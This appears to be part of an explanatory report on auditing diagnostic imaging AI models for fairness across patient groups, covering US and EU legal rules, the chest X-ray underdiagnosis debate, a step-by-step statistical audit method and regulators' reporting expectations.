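The main US rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on patient care decision support tools. These tools include software and paper triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

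The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools rely on "input variables or factors" that reflect a patient's race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool. The provision does not ban these inputs, so a hospital could use a model with age as an input if it knew this and had made reasonable efforts to reduce the risk.

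The wording clearly fits FairREAD and group thresholds, which openly use a variable that measures the patient's group. An ordinary chest X-ray model receives only pixels, and it is unclear whether an image from which a network could infer race counts as a factor that measures race. A hospital could read the duty narrowly and check only models that openly use demographic data. That would be a mistake, because the rule also contains a general ban on discriminating through such tools, whatever their inputs.

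Hospitals had to comply by May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and undergone a large reorganisation, leaving its enforcement plans unclear. A federal court later struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect, and according to the Federal Register notice (2026), the affected provisions are void to the extent that they extend sex discrimination to gender identity. The duties on decision tools therefore appear to stand for race, age and disability.

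Another change, described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), may matter more for race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under a final Title VI rule, HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects from a neutral rule, to determine whether discrimination has occurred. A model that never receives race but misses more disease in Black patients is a typical case of disparate impact. Using a race-specific threshold explicitly treats patients differently by race, even if the purpose is to close that gap.

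The change therefore probably makes it legally safer for a hospital to leave a racial gap alone than to correct it with race-specific thresholds, although Section 1557 still applies and courts have not yet settled how the two interact. It also strengthens the practical case for remedies that never use race at prediction time, such as better labels, separate thresholds for each imaging view and mild penalties during training. A hospital that wants to use race-specific thresholds should get legal advice first.

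In the European Union, the first obstacle is often getting the data. EU law gives ethnicity, but not age or sex, the strict protection reserved for special categories of personal data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process these categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. This permission covers auditing and correcting a model, but does not generally allow ethnicity to be used as an input to a model already in use. Anyone relying on it should check the version now in force.

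## How to assess whether a diagnostic model is fair

An auditor who compares a model's errors across patient groups will nearly always find gaps. These gaps are hard to explain because chance, wrong labels, differences in prevalence and a badly chosen threshold can all produce them, even if the model reads every group's images equally well. A dispute over chest X-ray models shows why an audit needs several steps.

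### The underdiagnosis dispute

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH images, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). They counted how often a network labelled ill patients "no finding". A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would put these patients at the back of the queue.

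On MIMIC-CXR, the networks made this mistake more often with women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were often higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH images, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, perhaps because the test set contained few patients over 80.

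Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the networks least often called healthy patients ill in the same groups where they most often called ill patients healthy. If the networks were simply worse at reading these groups' images, both kinds of mistake should have been more common. The team concluded that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these groups and might be amplifying a bias that doctors already had.

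Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the experiment could not show this. They first pointed to differences in prevalence. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. With a gap this large, a single threshold should produce unequal error rates even if the signs of disease mean the same thing in every group.

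Their other objection concerned the labels, which software had extracted from radiology reports. If the test labels repeat the doctors' mistakes, a model that copies those mistakes will look perfect, and a model that finds the missed disease will appear to raise false alarms. Researchers can detect underdiagnosis with the test data only if its labels are right. But a random split gives the training data equally good labels, so the networks could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

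Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the related objection that the groups differed in other ways that could affect the results. Lee (2022) reported in *Diagnosis* that the original team agreed with several points, including those about prevalence and the labelling software, but maintained that the biases in the datasets were real and that developers had to address them before hospitals used the models.

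The critics did not claim that the models were fair. If the labels are roughly right, the 2021 results describe what would happen to patients at that threshold, but do not establish why. A developer therefore cannot tell from them whether to change the threshold, the labels or the model.

### Step 1: choose the harm and the groups

The auditor should decide which mistake matters most before looking at any results, because different measures can favour different groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients and 500 of 1,000 old patients are ill. A model wrongly clears 30% of the ill young patients and 20% of the ill old ones, and correctly clears 80% of the healthy patients in both groups. The model is more likely to miss an ill patient who is young, but only 4% of the young patients it clears are ill, compared with 20% of the old ones.

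Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that, in their data, a larger share of ill patients was missed among women and the young, but a smaller share of the cleared patients in these groups was ill. They considered the share of ill patients missed more important for a model that decides who waits.

Some measures differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Accuracy, positive predictive value and the area under the precision-recall curve, a common alternative to AUROC, all depend on prevalence. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a free toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups. In its test on skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because cancer rates differed, but AUROC did not differ significantly. Ferrante and Echeveste warn about the Dice coefficient, which measures how much a model's outline of an organ overlaps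 with the correct one. Each missed pixel lowers the score more for small organs, so a model may seem to do worse on children than on adults.

The groups should include age, sex and, where hospitals record it, race, along with combinations of these that contain enough patients. They should also include technical groups, such as the position in which staff took the X-ray, since these often explain the demographic gaps. Some important groups have no recorded label. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested software that searches images for such groups, and reports that it can expose systematic gaps. An auditor who finds a group this way should confirm the gap on new patients, because a search through enough possible groups will turn up one with poor results by chance.

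### Step 2: separate ranking errors from threshold errors

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make very different numbers of mistakes in them. Suppose that the scores of healthy patients and the scores of ill patients each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Groups A and B differ only in that everyone in A scores 0.05 lower, and the threshold is 0.40 for both.

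| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of healthy patients | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average score of ill patients | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Healthy patients called positive | 7% | 16% |
| Ill patients called positive | 69% | 84% |

The model misses almost twice as many ill patients in group A, but raises fewer than half as many false alarms there. A threshold of 0.35 for group A would remove both differences. Seyyed-Kalantari's team also found that one kind of mistake rose as the other fell. This pattern fits selective underdiagnosis, but it can arise even when the model reads both groups' images equally well.

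An auditor needs to compare AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate for every group, because no choice of threshold can close a gap in AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues made these comparisons for 133 models and 702,206 images from ten public datasets. They froze 13 existing backbones and trained a simple classifier for each finding. Of the models, 117 detected 13 findings on chest X-rays, eight detected skin cancer and eight detected glaucoma. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to reach 80% sensitivity on separate validation images.

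Only two of the chest X-ray collections record race, so the main results come from one hospital in Boston and one at Stanford. A gap here is the difference between the highest and lowest values among the racial groups.

| Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
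| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median false positive gap expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

The racial groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50 of every 100 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 70 for White patients. Comparing only false positives would have suggested that the models served Hispanic patients better.

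The choice of backbone made little difference. The team repeated the tests on 299 more models, some with backbones trained on radiology reports with words for sex, race and age removed. No model had a significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital, but the gaps in false positives remained. These gaps were about as large with an untrained backbone with random weights.

But the lack of a significant AUROC gap is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Boston, a typical model needed a gap of about 0.08 to reach significance, even before the correction for testing many models. The team also added random noise to one group's scores to make the model rank that group's patients worse. When this produced a typical gap of 0.04, the test detected it only a quarter of the time. The models could therefore still rank patients modestly worse in some racial groups. Their labels also came from software,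 so the critics' objection to the 2021 study applies here too.

Lotfinia and colleagues applied a similar test to nine published studies. At most one of 34 gaps in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen reproduced the race gap for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR but found no significant gap in AUROC. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham (2026) kept a chest X-ray model's scores and changed only how its thresholds were set, which reduced missed disease in the worst-served groups.

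Age is an exception to this pattern. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models had significant age gaps in AUROC, so changing thresholds alone would not give all ages equally good results.

### Step 3: check calibration

A model may be right to give one group lower scores, because that group may have less disease. The auditor can check this by sorting each group's patients into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with the share of its patients who are ill. If the two clearly differ, the hospital should recalibrate the scores before it changes any threshold.

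The usual summary of this check, the expected calibration error, averages the mismatch over all the bands. Sutariya and Petersen warn that it makes small groups look badly calibrated, as do Ferrante and Echeveste. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten patients a score of 0.3, the share who are ill will typically differ from 0.3 by about 0.11 by chance alone. With 1,000 patients, the typical difference is about 0.01. An auditor should use a version that corrects for sample size, such as the one in *meval*, or compare samples of equal size.

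Calibration also helps explain why a good model can perform unequally across groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data represent the population well. If one group has had more exposure to pollution or worse health care, its patients will differ from others, and even the best possible model will usually perform differently on them.

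Suppose years of polluted air have left more people in group D than in group C with cloudy lungs that are hard to read. The model gives every patient the correct risk, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Score | Patients in group C | Of whom ill | Patients in group D | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 500 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Ill patients found | | 180 of 255 (71%) | | 90 of 275 (33%) |

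The model detects 71% of disease cases in group C and 33% in group D, although no score is wrong. At a threshold of 0.4, it would detect 86% in group C and 91% in group D, reversing the gap. Making the model less accurate for group C would narrow the original gap without helping anyone in group D.

Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary one. The auditor reweights the comparison population to have the same mix of patients as the group in question, then checks whether the gap remains. They reweight the whole test population, but reweighting group C alone makes the arithmetic simpler. If group C had the same number of patients at each score as group D, the model would also find 33% of the disease in group C, so the mix of scores explains the whole gap. If 240 of the 400 patients in group D with a score of 0.40 were ill, instead of 160, the model would find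 only 25% of that group's disease. The gap of eight percentage points that remained after reweighting would show that the model's scores were too low for group D.

An auditor can compare groups by matching patients on the image, the diagnosis or the score, and the right choice depends on how the groups differ. If the disease looks the same in both groups and only its prevalence differs, matching on the diagnosis removes the gap between them, as long as the model does not use the group. This condition often fails because networks can usually recognise the group from a chest X-ray. Matching on the score still works if the model predicts as well as possible for each group, and this tests whether the model is calibrated for each group.

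A model that gave every patient the average risk of their group would be perfectly calibrated by group and pass this test, but it would be useless for diagnosis, so the auditor also needs the AUROC from step 2. If patients' chances of entering the dataset depended on both their group and their diagnosis, the scores can pass on the test data but not on the hospital's patients. Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on simulated data and US census records, which are much simpler than medical images. They also assume that accurate prediction serves the goal of fairness, which is doubtful when the recorded diagnoses are biased.

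Seyyed-Kalantari's team holds that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because patients the model misses suffer the same harm whatever the cause. The two positions conflict less in practice than in principle. The ordinary comparison shows that the model misses two thirds of ill patients in group D, which is a good reason to offer them another test, and the controlled comparison shows that recalibrating the model would not help them.

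### Step 4: account for chance

The measured gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is almost never zero, even for a perfectly fair model. Suppose a model detects 80% of ill patients in each of four groups, and the auditor has 100 ill patients from each. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about eight percentage points on average. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 70%, the auditor would need about 290 ill patients from each of two groups. If 5% of patients are ill, that means about 5,800 patients per group.

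Measured gaps in error rates can be implausibly large when groups are small. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, report that the rate at which a model missed a breathing tube in the neck differed by 100 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Only 163 images, across all ages, showed such a tube.

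Counting images instead of patients makes chance differences look real, because 20 X-rays of one person provide less evidence than X-rays of 20 people. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining race gap was due to chance. A test that counted every image separately still found a significant gap in false positives 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

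They therefore built a test that randomly resamples patients, with all their images, to make 1,000 new test sets, each as large as the original. The variation between these sets shows how large a gap chance would produce if the groups were equal. When they shuffled the race labels, this test found a significant gap in false positives 5.2% of the time.

Auditing many groups also produces false positives. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups make 74 groups, counted separately and in every combination. A model that reports 14 findings then needs 1,036 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of them would look significant by chance even if the model were perfectly fair.

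The *meval* toolbox corrects for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 1,036, which gives about 0.00005. The next must be below 0.05 divided by 1,035, and so on until one fails. This keeps false alarms rare but can hide real gaps in small groups. Comparing fewer groups, chosen in advance, makes important gaps easier to detect.

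*meval* also reduces the number of comparisons by testing each group against one reference group instead of against every other group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, so a gap could come from sex, age or both. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses everyone outside the group as the reference, which is easier to interpret.

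An audit report should give the size of each gap, its confidence interval and the smallest gap that the test could have detected. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers clinical risk models for 16 diseases, warns that reporting only gap sizes or only p-values can "mislead in opposite directions". It reports its largest gaps, between combinations of race and insurance type, without significance tests. If an audit has 30 ill patients from a group and finds no significant gap, it is still unknown whether one exists.

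### Step 5: look for confounders

A gap too large to be chance may still come from something other than the attribute being tested. When Lotfinia's team pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models had significant race gaps in AUROC, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. These hospitals had different racial mixes, so part of the apparent race gap was a difference between hospitals. An audit that uses several hospitals should therefore report results for each one separately.

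Insurance is a similar case. Within hospitals, 59 models had a significant AUROC gap between insurance groups. But people aged 60 and over contributed 81% of the X-rays from patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 28% of the X-rays from patients on Medicaid. When the team compared patients of similar ages, no AUROC gap between insurance groups was significant, and the number of models with a significant gap in false positives fell from 116 to 18.

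The race gap in false positives was more persistent, remaining significant in 88 models after the team compared patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and X-rayed from the same direction. Something else must explain it, such as other illnesses, the reports that software used to label the X-rays, or the models' use of race.

Confounders can also hide bias. People with poor access to health care tend to reach the hospital later, when their disease is more advanced and easier to see. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore advise particular care when a model does as well on an under-represented group as on others, or better. If the data include severity, the auditor should compare patients with equally advanced disease. If not, a radiologist can grade severity in a sample of cases.

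Auditors can hold prevalence and group size constant by resampling the test set, as Gupta and colleagues did for race, sex and the direction of the X-ray. More accurate versions of their model did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups, so an auditor cannot assume that a more accurate model is fairer. Their results also varied by finding, so a model can be fair when detecting pneumonia but not when detecting a collapsed lung.

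### Step 6: compare the model with doctors

Without the model, patients will still depend on doctors, whose accuracy may also differ between groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their reports, with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays from CheXpert. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better on three findings, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did, especially between White men and Black women.

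The paper's p-values, one of which is about 10⁻²⁰⁶, overstate the strength of its evidence. A comparison of 666 images can't provide that much certainty, and the figure probably comes from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same images. Black patients make up about 5% of CheXpert, so the test set probably contains only a few dozen X-rays of them, and fewer that show any one finding. The team also averaged the radiologists' assessments, which reduces random variation in the doctors' results but not in the model's. They acknowledge that three radiologists are too few.

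A fair comparison between a model and doctors also has to consider the decision threshold. A radiologist who calls more X-rays abnormal will miss less disease in every group, so the auditor should compare them at a similar overall sensitivity. Doctors' decisions can show the same pattern as the models'. In one published study that Lotfinia's team reanalysed, dermatologists' error rates differed significantly between patient groups, but neither of their two AUROC gaps was significant.

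The right baseline depends on how the hospital will use the model. If the hospital will use it to decide whom radiologists see first, it should compare the model with the current queue. If radiologists will see the model's output while they read the image, the hospital should compare how they perform with and without it, since they may correct its mistakes or copy them.

Yang's team also tested whether radiologists can recognise race, which Gichoya's team had not done. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged the race of patients in 480 X-rays and did only slightly better than chance. A probe on CheXzero identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A radiologist checking the model's work therefore cannot be expected to notice from the images that it treats one racial group differently.

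### Step 7: repeat the audit where the model will be used

A model's fairness at one hospital often doesn't carry over to another, so a developer's audit cannot replace a local one. In Lotfinia's study, the group with the fewest false alarms was usually Hispanic patients in Boston and Black patients at Stanford, where the comparison did not include Hispanic patients. Yang's team found that CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps than a conventionally trained network on MIMIC-CXR, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on data from elsewhere.

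A hospital can run the model on its own patients for some months without showing doctors the results, then compare the scores with the final diagnoses. The hospital does not need the model's weights. The *meval* toolbox, for instance, works from a table of scores, diagnoses and patient attributes. Specialists should check the diagnoses for a sample of patients against biopsies, CT scans or later records.

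Small hospitals may need years to collect enough ill patients from some groups. They can combine their evidence by calculating the gap between groups within each hospital and then averaging the gaps, as Lotfinia's team did. This avoids mistaking differences between hospitals for differences between groups. Each hospital should repeat the audit after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the patients it serves.

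### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Lotfinia and colleagues note that reporting guidelines now call for results by patient subgroup. One example is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. *Tackling bias in AI datasets through the STANDING together initiative* (Ganapathi, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) announced an international project to write standards for health datasets. Under the project's final recommendations, those who publish datasets should document which groups the data cover and which they leave out. Developers should identify groups at risk of harm in advance and evaluate the model's performance in those groups.

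In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, according to Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026). Diagnostic imaging models therefore remain subject to the FDA's device rules.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups, according to the text reprinted by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells write in *AI as health care* that the agency increasingly expects developers to test models on representative populations.

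The FDA has put a final version of its draft AI guidance on its B-list of lower-priority planned guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so the draft was probably not final by then. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before approval and monitor them afterwards.

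The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The instructions for use must also state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in 2026.

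None of these documents calls for demographic invariance. They cover who is in the data and how well the model works for each group. A developer can report this even if the model can recognise a patient's age, sex or race. The documents also set no limit on performance gaps between groups, so a hospital has to decide how large a gap it will accept and should write that limit down before the audit begins.
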